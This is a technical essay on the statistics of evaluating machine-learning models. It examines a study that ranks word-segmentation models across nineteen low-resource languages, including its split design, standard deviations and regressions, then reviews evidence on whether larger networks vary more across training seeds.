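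Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, had already found that model rankings on such small datasets often change from one sample to another. They sampled 50 datasets of equal size from a language's word list, split each one five times at a ratio of 3:2, and averaged each model's five F1 scores. With 2,000 Russian words per dataset, a neural model beat six others on the first dataset but was best on only 12% of the 50. The full ranking from the first dataset held on no other dataset, or 2% of the total. Across all languages and sizes, the full ranking held most often for Zulu with 4,000 words, at 56%. Rankings change easily when several models score almost the same, and five of the seven Russian averages were within 0.7 points of each other on a scale of 100.

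In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022) later compared ways of splitting speech recordings in five languages. They used only one type of model, so they had no ranking of models to test.

### How Liu and Dorr divided the words

The word lists run from 595 words in Hupa, a critically endangered language of California, to 10,040 in Zulu. Liu and Dorr kept each word only once, because a program can simply copy the answer for a word it has seen in training. For each language they then did the following:

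1. Set aside a random 10% of the list as a *new test sample*, and do this ten times, starting from the full list each time.
2. For each new test sample, split the remaining words 9:1 into a training set and an evaluation set, three times.
3. Repeat both steps with new test samples of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

Ten samples with three splits each give 30 combinations at each size. Each trained model gets two scores, one on its evaluation set and one on the new test sample. Liu and Dorr ran the procedure with both random and adversarial splits in step 2, then repeated all of it with adversarially chosen new test samples in step 1. That makes 600 training sets per language and 11,400 in total.

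A larger new test sample leaves fewer words for training. With a 10% test sample, the models train on 81% of the list, and with a 50% sample, they train on 45%. In Hupa, that is a drop from 482 words to 268. A larger test sample therefore gives a steadier measurement of a weaker model. Payne and Kodner (2025) show in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That* that such a side effect can be misleading. Earlier work on the related task of inflecting words had reported that accuracy dropped by 30% on unseen lemmas, or dictionary forms, but its splits also had nearly 30% fewer lemmas to train on. With their own splitting method, Payne and Kodner found an average drop of 11%.

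### The four models

The conditional random field, or CRF, segments a word by tagging each letter as the beginning, middle or end of a morpheme, or as a morpheme by itself. It chooses each tag based on the strings of letters around that letter and the previous letter's tag. In "avocados", the first "a" begins a morpheme, the second "o" ends it, and the "s" is a morpheme by itself.

The other three are neural sequence-to-sequence models, which read a word letter by letter and write it out again with an exclamation mark at each boundary. Unlike the CRF, they can misspell the word while copying it. One is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory along the sequence, and the other two are Transformers, which relate all the letters to each other through attention. The larger Transformer has six encoder and six decoder layers, eight attention heads and 512-dimensional embeddings. The tiny one has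 two encoder and two decoder layers, two attention heads and 64-dimensional embeddings.

| Model | Approximate number of weights in its layers | Mean F1, random splits |
|---|---|---|
| CRF | depends on the letter strings in the data | 0.80 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 6 million | 0.67 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 44 million | 0.56 |
| Tiny Transformer, 2 layers | 0.13 million | 0.68 |

The weight counts are calculated from the published dimensions and exclude the small letter tables. The scores reflect default settings, which Liu and Dorr used in every language without tuning. A 44-million-weight network trained on a few hundred words might do better with other settings.

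The CRF came first in all nineteen languages. The order CRF, tiny Transformer, LSTM, large Transformer best described twelve languages overall. In six others the LSTM came second, and in Akan the tiny Transformer came last.

To see whether rankings carry over to new words, Liu and Dorr ranked the models on each evaluation set and again on the matching new test sample, using scores averaged over three seeds. With random new test samples, the two rankings agreed in 91.47% of cases for random splits and 90.26% for adversarial ones. Because the LSTM and the tiny Transformer scored almost the same, Liu and Dorr merged the two most common orders before counting, so a swap between those two models does not count as a disagreement. Both rankings come from the same trained models, so the 91.47% measures how well a ranking holds when the test words change, not how well it holds when the models are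 retrained on different words.

The 1.21-point advantage for random splits is small for this amount of data. Each percentage is based on 2,850 combinations, and if these were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. With adversarial new test samples, the percentages were 78.67 and 75.79, a clearer gap of 2.88 points.

### Which scores the standard deviations describe

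For each language, model and size, Liu and Dorr calculated the standard deviation of F1 over the 30 combinations, then averaged these standard deviations over languages and models. Most of the averages were below 0.03. The CRF's scores varied least and the tiny Transformer's varied most.

The paper's text describes these figures as being for each size of new test sample, but the caption of the accompanying graph refers to the size of the evaluation set. For a word list of median length (1,686 words), the new test samples have between 169 and 843 words and the evaluation sets between 84 and 152, so the noise from the test items would be quite different. The appendix gives a mean and a standard deviation for every language. Under adversarial splits, its means average 0.79 for the CRF and 0.67 for the tiny Transformer, which matches the scores on the new test samples but not those on the evaluation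 sets (0.76 and 0.59). The appendix deviations therefore describe scores on new test samples, and those in the graph probably do too.

Averaged over languages, the appendix figures for random splits are as follows. The originals have only two decimals, so the third is approximate.

| Model | Mean standard deviation, 19 languages | Without Akan, English and Swahili | 19 languages, adversarial new test samples |
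|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.104 |
| LSTM | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.108 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.085 |
| Tiny Transformer | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.095 |

The neural models' deviations are higher here than the 0.03 in the text. This is probably because the appendix pools the five test sizes, so the fall in scores as the training set shrinks adds to the spread.

The CRF had the lowest deviation, or tied for it, in every language. The tiny Transformer's high spread was not consistent across languages, since its deviation was higher than the LSTM's in six, lower in six and equal in seven. Without Akan, English and Swahili, the three neural models have the same spread, and each has a median deviation of 0.04.

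A few failed training runs could account for this. In Akan, the tiny Transformer had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If one score in twenty were 0 and the rest were 0.70, the mean and deviation would be the same as these. Liu and Dorr don't publish the individual scores, so this is a guess, but the English results also suggest it. In English, the tiny Transformer's deviation was 0.10 with random splits and 0.05 with adversarial ones, while its mean hardly changed. The same standard deviation can come from occasional failed runs or from scores that always vary, and the two problems need different remedies.

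The order is different in the last column of the table, where the large Transformer is lowest and the CRF is second highest. Liu and Dorr report similar patterns with adversarial new test samples. The pooled figures do not confirm this, but it may be true at each fixed size, because pooling adds more spread when the difficulty of the test sample changes with its size.

### Low spread and the ranking

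Liu and Dorr take the small variation as further validation of their rankings. A standard deviation can only support a ranking in relation to the gap between the models, and the relevant spread is that of the paired difference. For models A and B on the same split,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The appendix gives the variance of each model's scores but not their covariance. If the scores were uncorrelated, the difference between the CRF and the LSTM would have a standard deviation of √(0.021² + 0.041²), or about 0.046. It would normally be smaller, because the same hard words lower both models' scores. The CRF's average lead over the runner-up was about 0.12, more than two and a half times as large, so a single split would almost always put the CRF first in a language where it led by that much.

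The low variation does not help to rank the tiny Transformer and the LSTM. For this pair, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.066, while the mean gap over the nineteen languages is 0.010, with a standard error of 0.009. Even if their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 0.023, more than twice the gap. Going by the mean scores in the appendix, the tiny Transformer led in eleven languages and the LSTM in seven, with a tie in Swahili. In the six languages where the LSTM came second, the two were mostly less than 0.02 apart.

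Averaging over languages also hides how much the CRF's lead depends on the amount of data. In the three longest lists, the CRF beat the best neural model by 0.01 (Zulu), 0.03 (Seneca) and 0.02 (Indonesian). In Popoluca, Tepehua and Shipibo-Konibo, with about 800 to 1,100 words, it led by around 0.3. The median lead is 0.07. With 10,000 words, the CRF and the LSTM should nearly tie, even though their averages are 0.80 and 0.67. In Zulu, both models had a standard deviation of 0.01, so if their scores were uncorrelated, the LSTM would win on about one split in four.

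Test-item noise also depends on the length of the word list. A new 50% test sample has 298 words in Hupa and 5,020 in Zulu, about 17 times as many, so the noise in Zulu should be about a quarter as large. The CRF's standard deviation was 0.03 in Hupa and 0.01 in Zulu, a difference that an average over all nineteen languages hides.

Liu and Prud'hommeaux show the effect of test size more directly by scoring all 250 trained copies of the best model for their Russian datasets, a CRF that uses the previous four labels, on many new test sets. F1 ranged from 57 to 90 with 50 words per test set and from 71 to 79 with 1,000 words. The average was about 75 at every size.

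### Thirty combinations are not thirty trials

At any one size, three of the 30 scores come from the same new test sample. Their training sets are also nearly the same, since two random training sets from one remainder share about 90% of their words. Scores from different new test samples are related too, because all the samples come from one list, so two 50% samples share about half their words.

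Let r be the correlation between two scores that share a new test sample, and q the correlation between two scores that do not. Each score has two partners of the first kind and 27 of the second, so if v is the variance of one score,

variance of the average of 30 scores = v(1 + 2r + 27q)/30.

If r is 0.8 and the test fraction stands in for q, as Nadeau and Bengio proposed, the variance for test samples of 10% is 5.3v/30, about what six independent scores would give. For samples of 50%, it is 16.1v/30, about what two would give. The value of r is invented, but it has little effect in the second case, where overlap between test samples causes most of the increase in variance.

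The overlap also makes the standard deviation underestimate the spread over fresh word lists. On the same assumptions, it would be about 8% too low for samples of 10% and 31% too low for samples of 50%. At a given sample size, the bias is about the same for two architectures if their correlations are similar. But the bias grows with sample size, so a standard deviation that stays level as the test samples grow could hide a real increase.

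### Comparing two standard deviations

A standard deviation calculated from a sample has sampling error. For n independent scores from a normal distribution, its standard error is roughly the true value divided by √(2(n − 1)). With n = 30 this is 13%, so a measured 0.040 could easily come from a true value between 0.030 and 0.050. Two such standard deviations differ significantly at the 5% level only if one is at least about 1.45 times the other. If only the ten new test samples count as independent, the standard error is 24% and the ratio must be at least about 2.

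By this standard, the CRF's deviation of about half the LSTM's would be a borderline result in any single language. It is convincing because the CRF's deviation is lower in eighteen languages and equal in Zulu. The tiny Transformer's average deviation is 1.25 times the LSTM's, a difference far too small to detect in one language. Occasional failed runs make these comparisons less certain, because the 13% figure assumes a normal distribution and a few extreme scores can easily double it.

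The *Brown-Forsythe test* works better when scores are not normally distributed. It replaces each score with its distance from the median of its own group and compares the average distances with an ordinary analysis of variance. Suppose one model scores 0.78, 0.80 and 0.81, and another 0.60, 0.68 and 0.72. The distances are 0.02, 0 and 0.01 for the first model and 0.08, 0 and 0.04 for the second, with averages of 0.01 and 0.04. The analysis of variance then tests whether averages that far apart could be due to chance.

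It assumes that all the scores are independent, and in a design like Liu and Dorr's they are not. Each model's 30 scores overlap, as described above, and all the models train and test on the same splits. The *Pitman-Morgan test* accounts for the pairing between models. For two models A and B, the covariance of A + B with A − B equals the variance of A minus the variance of B, so the variances are equal exactly when the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. The test checks that correlation, but it still requires the 30 combinations to be independent of each other.

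An analyst can avoid both problems by treating each language as a single observation. The analyst calculates one standard deviation per model in each language, takes the difference between two models, and repeatedly draws nineteen languages with replacement to see how much the average difference varies. Dependence among splits is confined to each language, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison.

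Based on the published, rounded figures, the LSTM's standard deviation is on average 0.021 higher than the CRF's, with a standard error of 0.004 estimated by resampling languages. The tiny Transformer's standard deviation is on average 0.011 higher than the LSTM's, with a standard error of 0.008, so the difference could well be zero. More than a third of the resamples leave out Akan, and the average difference across the other eighteen languages is only 0.004.

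Even whole languages are not entirely independent. Mexicanero and Nahuatl belong to the same family, and the Akan, Swahili and Telugu lists come from one annotation project. Resampling families or projects instead of languages would be more cautious, but it would leave fewer units to draw from.

### Whether score level explains the order

A score near 1 has little room to vary. The binomial standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n), is largest at p = 0.5. This formula does not strictly apply to F1, but it gives a rough idea of how much the models' standard deviations should differ merely because their average scores do.

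| Model | Mean F1 | Spread expected from score level (CRF = 1) | Observed spread (CRF = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Tiny Transformer | 0.68 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 1.18 | 2.0 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 0.56 | 1.24 | 2.1 |

Based on score level alone, the CRF should vary least, and it does, but score level accounts for only about a fifth of the excess variation in the neural models. The large Transformer should also vary most, not the tiny one. Another way to remove the effect of score level is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and multiplies a standard deviation by roughly 1/(p(1 − p)). The CRF still varies least on that scale, but the neural models' spreads are about 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the CRF's, instead of 2.0 to 2.5 times.

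Score level may affect the standard deviation indirectly, through the learning curve. When a model is still improving quickly with every extra hundred words, its scores will also depend strongly on which words it gets, and pooling different training sizes will spread them further. In Zulu, where the LSTM had nearly caught up with the CRF in score, their standard deviations were equal.

The Russian datasets fit this explanation too. The neural model's average was within a point of the better CRFs' averages, and its standard deviation was 0.85 points, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for those CRFs. The simplest CRF, which ignores neighbouring labels and scored about 16 points lower, had a standard deviation of 0.87. These are deviations of averages over five splits, so they are not comparable with Liu and Dorr's. In the smallest Persian datasets, with 500 words, the gap between the best and worst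 score was 11.5 points for a CRF and 11.2 for the neural model, so CRFs are evidently not steadier in every setting. Seneca is a counterexample to the learning-curve explanation, since the large Transformer scored 0.78 and the CRF 0.95, but both had a standard deviation of 0.01.

### Variance components

All of these comparisons reduce a layered design to one standard deviation. A *linear mixed-effects model* keeps the layers separate by describing each score as a sum of *fixed effects*, which are the particular things being compared, and *random effects*, which represent draws from a larger population. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed such models for relating the effects of seeds and hyperparameters. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses them both to test differences between systems and to measure where the variation comes from.

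For Liu and Dorr's design one could write

score = overall mean + architecture + language + architecture × language + new test sample + split + residual,

with architecture as the fixed effect and the rest as random. The term architecture × language captures the fact that the CRF leads by 0.32 in Shipibo-Konibo and 0.01 in Zulu. Fitting the model gives a variance for each random term, called a *variance component*. Together they show whether a researcher who wants a more precise comparison should add splits, test samples or languages. A fuller version would include architecture × new test sample, because some samples suit one architecture better than another.

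Hagmann and colleagues use a *likelihood ratio test* to check whether the architectures differ. They fit the model with and without the architecture effect and compare how probable each version makes the observed scores. If leaving out the effect lowers that probability enough, the difference is statistically significant. The analyst can also add a property of the data, such as word rarity, and test whether one system's advantage changes with it.

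They then calculate a *reliability coefficient*,

φ = σ²(objects) / (σ²(objects) + σ²(error)),

where the objects are whatever the measurement is meant to tell apart, and the error includes every other component. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent.

Hagmann and colleagues give the example of a method for fine-tuning BART, a language model, to summarise news articles. Scores measure word overlap with human summaries. The best run of the new method scored 44.72, and the best run of ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.15. They then included 30 configurations, which combined the original researchers' three penalty strengths and two kinds of noise with five new seeds. The new method's average score fell to 41.06, below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

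The articles themselves accounted for about 56% of the variance, the penalty strength for 15%, and the seeds and the type of noise together for about 1%, with the remainder unexplained. Varying only the seeds would therefore have made the method look very stable. With articles as the objects of measurement, φ was about 0.56, or moderate. On another version of the overlap measure, the penalty strength accounted for 28% of the variance and φ fell to 0.48.

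The meaning of φ depends on which objects are being measured. With articles as the objects, a high φ means that the scores consistently separate easy articles from hard ones. A test set with a wider mix of articles would raise φ without making comparisons between systems more trustworthy. For ranking architectures, the architectures should be the objects. The variance of Liu and Dorr's four means (0.80, 0.67, 0.56 and 0.68) is about 0.0096. If one score within a language has a standard deviation of 0.04, the error variance is 0.0016, and φ is 0.0096/0.0112, or 0.86. For the LSTM and the tiny Transformer alone, the variance of the means is 0.00005, and with the same error variance φ is 0.03. Both values of φ are optimistic for anyone working on a new language, because they leave out the architecture × language interaction.

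A standard mixed-effects model assumes that the residual variance is the same for all architectures, so it can't show whether one architecture's scores vary less than another's. Testing this requires extending the model with a separate residual variance for each architecture, then comparing it with the standard model using another likelihood ratio test.

### The separate regressions

Liu and Dorr fitted an ordinary linear regression for each language. They had wanted to fit a mixed-effects model with language as a random effect, but decided that their 91,200 scores were too many. The regressions predict F1 from the type of split, the architecture, and properties of the data such as the share of morphemes in the evaluation set that also occur in training. Random splits had a significantly positive coefficient in sixteen of the nineteen languages and a significantly negative one in Wixarika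 and German.

Those coefficients are hard to interpret. In Zulu the coefficient is 1.90, although F1 cannot exceed 1. The regressions include interactions between the type of split and the other variables, so the coefficient for the split gives its effect when the interacting variables are all zero. Unless the variables were centred first, that means a dataset with no shared morphemes, unlike the real data. In Wixarika the coefficient is −0.30, yet random splits gave equal or higher average scores on new test samples for all four architectures, so the sign of the coefficient is not a guide to the average effect there.

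An ordinary regression also treats its rows as independent, but each language's 4,800 scores come from only 100 new test samples, so the p-values are probably much too small. The regressions model the average score, so they don't measure the differences in spread. They do give a hint about the outliers, since they explained more than 80% of the variance in F1 in most languages but only 59% in Akan and 51% in Swahili, two of the three languages with the neural models' most extreme deviations.

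### Later studies

In *What data should I include in my POS tagging training set?*, Liu, Jasbi and colleagues (2025) chose a CRF for part-of-speech tagging in 60 languages, citing Liu and Dorr. The CRF consistently beat the tiny Transformer in preliminary tests, so its advantage on limited data appeared in a second task as well. They did not examine the spread of scores. They tested on each corpus's predefined test set and drew three random initial training sets, and the choice of initial set made no observable difference to the results.

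They fitted a mixed-effects regression for each corpus, with the part-of-speech tag as a random effect, so their statistics are closer to what Hagmann and colleagues recommend. They also fitted growth curves, which estimate how fast accuracy rises with training data and where it levels off, with an interval around each estimate. Fitting such curves to several architectures over many splits could test the learning-curve explanation for the neural models' larger spread.

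*DUET* (2026) applies repeated sampling to segmentation with even smaller datasets. It introduces a method that learns from unsegmented text and tests it on samples of 8 to 128 sentences, drawn 64 times in each of five languages. The method's average F1 on morphemes was 0.484, against 0.463 for Morfessor, an established system, and 0.448 for leaving every word whole. The bands around the learning curves show one standard deviation on either side, not the standard error, so two methods' bands can overlap heavily even when 64 draws are enough to establish which has the higher average on those texts.

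## Whether larger networks vary more than smaller ones

Liu and Dorr's large Transformer had more than 300 times as many weights as their tiny one, but its scores did not vary more from split to split. Two sizes trained on very small datasets are too little evidence to show whether larger networks vary more in general. Most studies with more sizes use a single split and change only the seed, so their results reflect randomness in training but not in the choice of examples. These studies show no general tendency for larger networks to vary more, although some large networks have had more failed runs than their smaller versions.

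### One hundred seeds per model

In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each model 100 times on the same split, changing only the seed. They compared model sizes using 122 sets of 100 scores, 28 from image classification and 94 from time-series forecasting.

The image models were ResNets, which are convolutional networks numbered by their number of layers, and Vision Transformers (ViTs), which are Transformers applied to patches of an image. Most started from random weights, but some ViTs were pretrained on other images. The two CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each, Oxford Flowers has 1,020 and UC Merced has 420. The last four columns give the standard deviation of accuracy over the 100 seeds, in percentage points.

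| Network | Weights, millions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Oxford Flowers | UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.44 | – | – |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.41 | – | – |
| ResNet-110 | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.49 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | – | – | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | – | – | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | – | – | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.5 | – | – | 1.08 | 0.96 |
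| ViT-Small | 21.7 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| ViT-Base | 85.8 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| ViT-Tiny, pretrained | 5.5 | – | – | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| ViT-Small, pretrained | 21.7 | – | – | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained | 85.8 | – | – | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Score variability did not consistently rise or fall with network size. On both CIFAR datasets, the middle-sized ResNet varied most. On Oxford Flowers, the spread grew with size in networks trained from scratch and shrank with size in pretrained ones. The smaller network had the lower standard deviation in 17 of the 26 pairs within families. If either network were equally likely to have the lower one, a count of at least 17 would occur about 8% of the time. Across all 56 pairs, including those between a ResNet and a ViT, the smaller network had the lower standard deviation in 34.

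Coakley and Gundersen also counted outliers, which they defined as scores more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the middle half of the distribution. The larger image network had fewer outliers in 30 pairs, the smaller one had fewer in 12, and 14 pairs were tied. No difference by size in image classification, including this one, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

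The forecasting results show a stronger tendency for smaller models to vary less, but much of it comes from one model. Coakley and Gundersen measured the mean absolute error of four models that predicted electricity, traffic and weather data at several horizons. The smaller model had the lower standard deviation in 111 of 138 pairs. The largest model, Autoformer, varied most in all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, which accounts for 70 of the 111. Pairs among the other three models split 41 to 27 in favour of the smaller one. Between the two middle-sized models, the larger (iTransformer) varied less in 13 cases and the smaller (TSMixer) in eight, with one tie in the published figures. The 138 pairs are also not independent, since they come from only 94 standard deviations.

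Autoformer was also the least accurate of the four in all 24 combinations. On one dataset, its average error rose from 0.459 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) to 0.511 after ten, while the gap between its best and worst runs tripled. Overfitting specific to this design could therefore explain its spread just as well as its size could.

The smallest model, NLinear, had the lowest standard deviation in 16 of the 24 combinations, but its scores were often strongly skewed towards high error. In one combination, where 11 of its 100 runs were high-error outliers, its standard deviation was five times iTransformer's. Across all pairs of forecasting models, the larger had fewer high-error outliers in 78 and the smaller in 47. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that size does not systematically affect how robust a model is to the seed.

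### Seed spread as noise from the test set

Scores can vary across seeds even if none of the trained networks is better than the others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (first released in 2023 as *Calibrated Chaos*), Jordan (2024) trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

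Jordan first split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images to check whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best run on the first half was not above average on the second. If some runs had produced better networks, they should have done well on both halves.

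Next, Jordan looked at individual images. One was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If success on one had nothing to do with success on the other, both would be right in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each run therefore behaves roughly as if it tossed a separate biased coin for each doubtful image. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. With n images and independent errors, the variance of test accuracy over seeds is

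(1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

Any variance beyond this comes from real differences between the trained networks. Subtracting this baseline from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. For the 64-epoch runs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 for accuracy on the test set. A ResNet-18 trained 1,000 times on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, gave almost the same estimate.

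The coin tosses follow from a property called *class-wise calibration*. If 30% of runs call a certain group of images cats, then about 30% of those images really are cats. Take a task with two classes, and images that a share q of runs labels positive. By calibration, a share q of them are positive. A run makes a mistake with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its success on any one image is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate. If true accuracy barely changes between runs, the variance of the test score is therefore

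error rate / (2n).

This formula predicted the spread almost perfectly across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. With more classes, calibration guarantees only a lower bound on the spread, but the formula is still a reasonable guide when most doubtful images are about equally likely to belong to either of two classes. It predicts a spread of 0.17 points for Jordan's ten-class runs, close to the observed 0.15.

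The formula does not depend on network size. Suppose a large and a small network both have a true error rate of 6%, and both train as reliably as Jordan's ResNet. On 10,000 test images, each network's score will have a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.17 points, and the difference between single runs of the two will have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. A single pair of runs can therefore easily put either network 0.2 points ahead. On 1,000 images, the two standard deviations rise to 0.55 and 0.77 points. Averaging over more seeds reduces this noise, but it does not remove any advantage one network has because the particular test images suit it. If the large network's scores vary across seeds much more than the formula gives, its true error rate probably does change from run to run, since higher accuracy alone should make the spread smaller.

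The formula accounts for most of the spread in the table above. In 25 of the 28 cases, the observed standard deviation is between 0.72 and 1.28 times the prediction. The larger pretrained ViTs vary less on Oxford Flowers, with standard deviations of 0.33, 0.18 and 0.18 from smallest to largest, but the formula predicts a similar drop (0.31, 0.15 and 0.15) because their error falls from 2.0% to 0.4%. The three exceptions are ResNet-56 on both CIFAR datasets, at more than three times the prediction, and ResNet-101 on Oxford Flowers, at 1.8 times. ResNet-110, twice as deep as ResNet-56, stayed close to the prediction on CIFAR-10. It was trained with a five-epoch learning-rate warm-up because it had trouble converging. ResNet-56 had no warm-up, which may be why this mid-sized network was the unstable one.

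New splits would add noise to this spread over seeds because the test images would change. For ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the binomial formula gives this noise a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even if training on different images changed nothing, compared with 0.93 over seeds. The noise depends on accuracy and test-set size, not on the number of weights. At equal accuracy, larger networks would vary more over splits only if they were more sensitive to the choice of training examples or to the seed.

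### Fine-tuning runs that failed

The belief that large networks are unstable comes largely from BERT, a language model that researchers pretrain on plain text and then fine-tune, or train briefly, on a labelled task. On small datasets, some fine-tuning runs of the 24-layer BERT-large scored no better than a system that always gives the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) call these "failed runs" in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, and confirm earlier reports that the 12-layer BERT-base did not have the problem.

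Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause fine-tuning runs to fail, as many researchers believed. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT-large on each with 25 seeds. After the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, the failures disappeared on two datasets and only one run failed on the third. The reduced data had led to more failures mainly because three epochs of it contain fewer training steps.

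In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers almost vanished, so those layers hardly learned. The standard recipe also left out a correction in the Adam optimiser that makes the earliest steps smaller (the first is about a third of its uncorrected size). Restoring the correction and training longer at a low learning rate made BERT-large far more stable. The large model was more fragile under the original recipe, but its size did not make failure inevitable.

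Jordan later fine-tuned both BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After subtracting test-set noise, Jordan estimated 0.21 and 2.08, which makes the real difference tenfold rather than threefold. These runs lasted three epochs and had no learning-rate warm-up, so they may again show the effect of the training recipe on a large model.

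On a task with much more data, size made little difference to the spread of overall accuracy. For *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every copy five times. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size. Individual answers were less stable. Two fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model disagreed on 7.2% of items at the smallest size and 8.6% at the largest.

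These results fit together because model size had opposite effects on variance in the two training stages. Between the smallest and largest models, variance per item from fine-tuning seeds rose from 0.036 to 0.043, while variance from pretraining seeds fell from 0.017 to 0.007, so the totals are almost equal. If errors are independent across the roughly 9,800 test items, scores at both sizes should have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, in line with what Zhong and colleagues measured.

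### Architecture search with noisy scores

Neural architecture search is the automatic trial of many network designs to find the best one. Searches usually train each candidate once, with one seed and one split. Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, tested this on networks that outline organs in medical scans. On a prostate dataset with 30 scans, the best network changed when they changed either the seed or the split. Among the top 20% of networks, the rank correlation between two seeds was below 0.1, and so was the correlation between two splits. (Correlations are always weaker within a narrow band of good networks than over the full range.)

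They then ran 30 comparisons between two networks whose scores differed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The better network scored higher in 57% of comparisons when each network was trained once, in 70% with five-fold cross-validation, and in 97% when the cross-validation was done three times.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the winner's score. With the largest budget, one search algorithm's best networks averaged 0.777 on the single validation set but 0.719 after retraining on new seeds and splits. When the same algorithm used five-fold cross-validation, the figures were 0.728 and 0.722. The cross-validated search tried a fifth as many designs and found slightly better ones. The study shows how easily one run per size can produce a false ranking of sizes, but not whether larger designs have noisier scores.

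### Pretraining runs and image generators

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was largely stable. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss. If two bad runs fell at random among the fifty, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time, and they would share a size, whichever it was, about 18% of the time. The result is a reason to look for failures in larger models, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

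The published variances can't be compared between sizes, because the scores were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each size before being averaged over four tasks. They do show whether runs that score well on one task also score well on the others. The variance of the average would be about 0.25 if the noise in the four tasks were independent, and 1 if the tasks agreed perfectly. It was between 0.58 and 0.84 for the four smaller sizes and 0.98 for the largest. So the runs seem to have differed somewhat in real quality at every size, unlike the runs of Jordan's image classifiers.

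In fine-tuning, too, the spread in scores between random seeds can exceed the test set's sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was roughly twice the sampling error of the 1,000-item benchmark.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of size. In *The FID Lottery*, they trained several hundred image generators of one design at four sizes. They scored them by FID, which measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They used μP, which scales a network's weights and updates so that the best learning rate stays the same at every width.

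The standard deviation over training seeds was about 1–2% of the average FID at every network size. In the configuration with the most runs, retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network, so most of the spread came from training. Whether size has an effect depends partly on whether spread is measured as a percentage or in FID points, because the same percentage is fewer points when the FID is lower. At 1.3%, a network with an FID of 35 has a standard deviation of about 0.46, and one with an FID of 10 has 0.13.

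### What else changes with size

Accuracy usually changes with network size, and the expected spread of scores changes with accuracy, as in word segmentation. Tuning can also affect the comparison, even when accuracy hardly changes. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. A learning rate that suits a small network but is slightly too high for a large one could therefore make size look like the cause of instability. Coakley and Gundersen list one learning rate per model family and dataset, not per network size.

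Training length affects variability most when training is short. Jordan's runs had a standard deviation of 0.56 points after 4 epochs and 0.15 after 64, and most of the spread at 4 epochs reflected real differences between networks. In Coakley and Gundersen's study, the gap between the best and worst ResNet-20 runs on CIFAR-10 fell from 11 points after 10 epochs to 1.2 after 200. The effect seems to fade once training is long enough. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variance on CIFAR-10 for training lengths from 50 to 2,000 epochs, although accuracy differed by up to about 2%. A larger and a smaller network trained for the same number of epochs may be at different stages of this decline.

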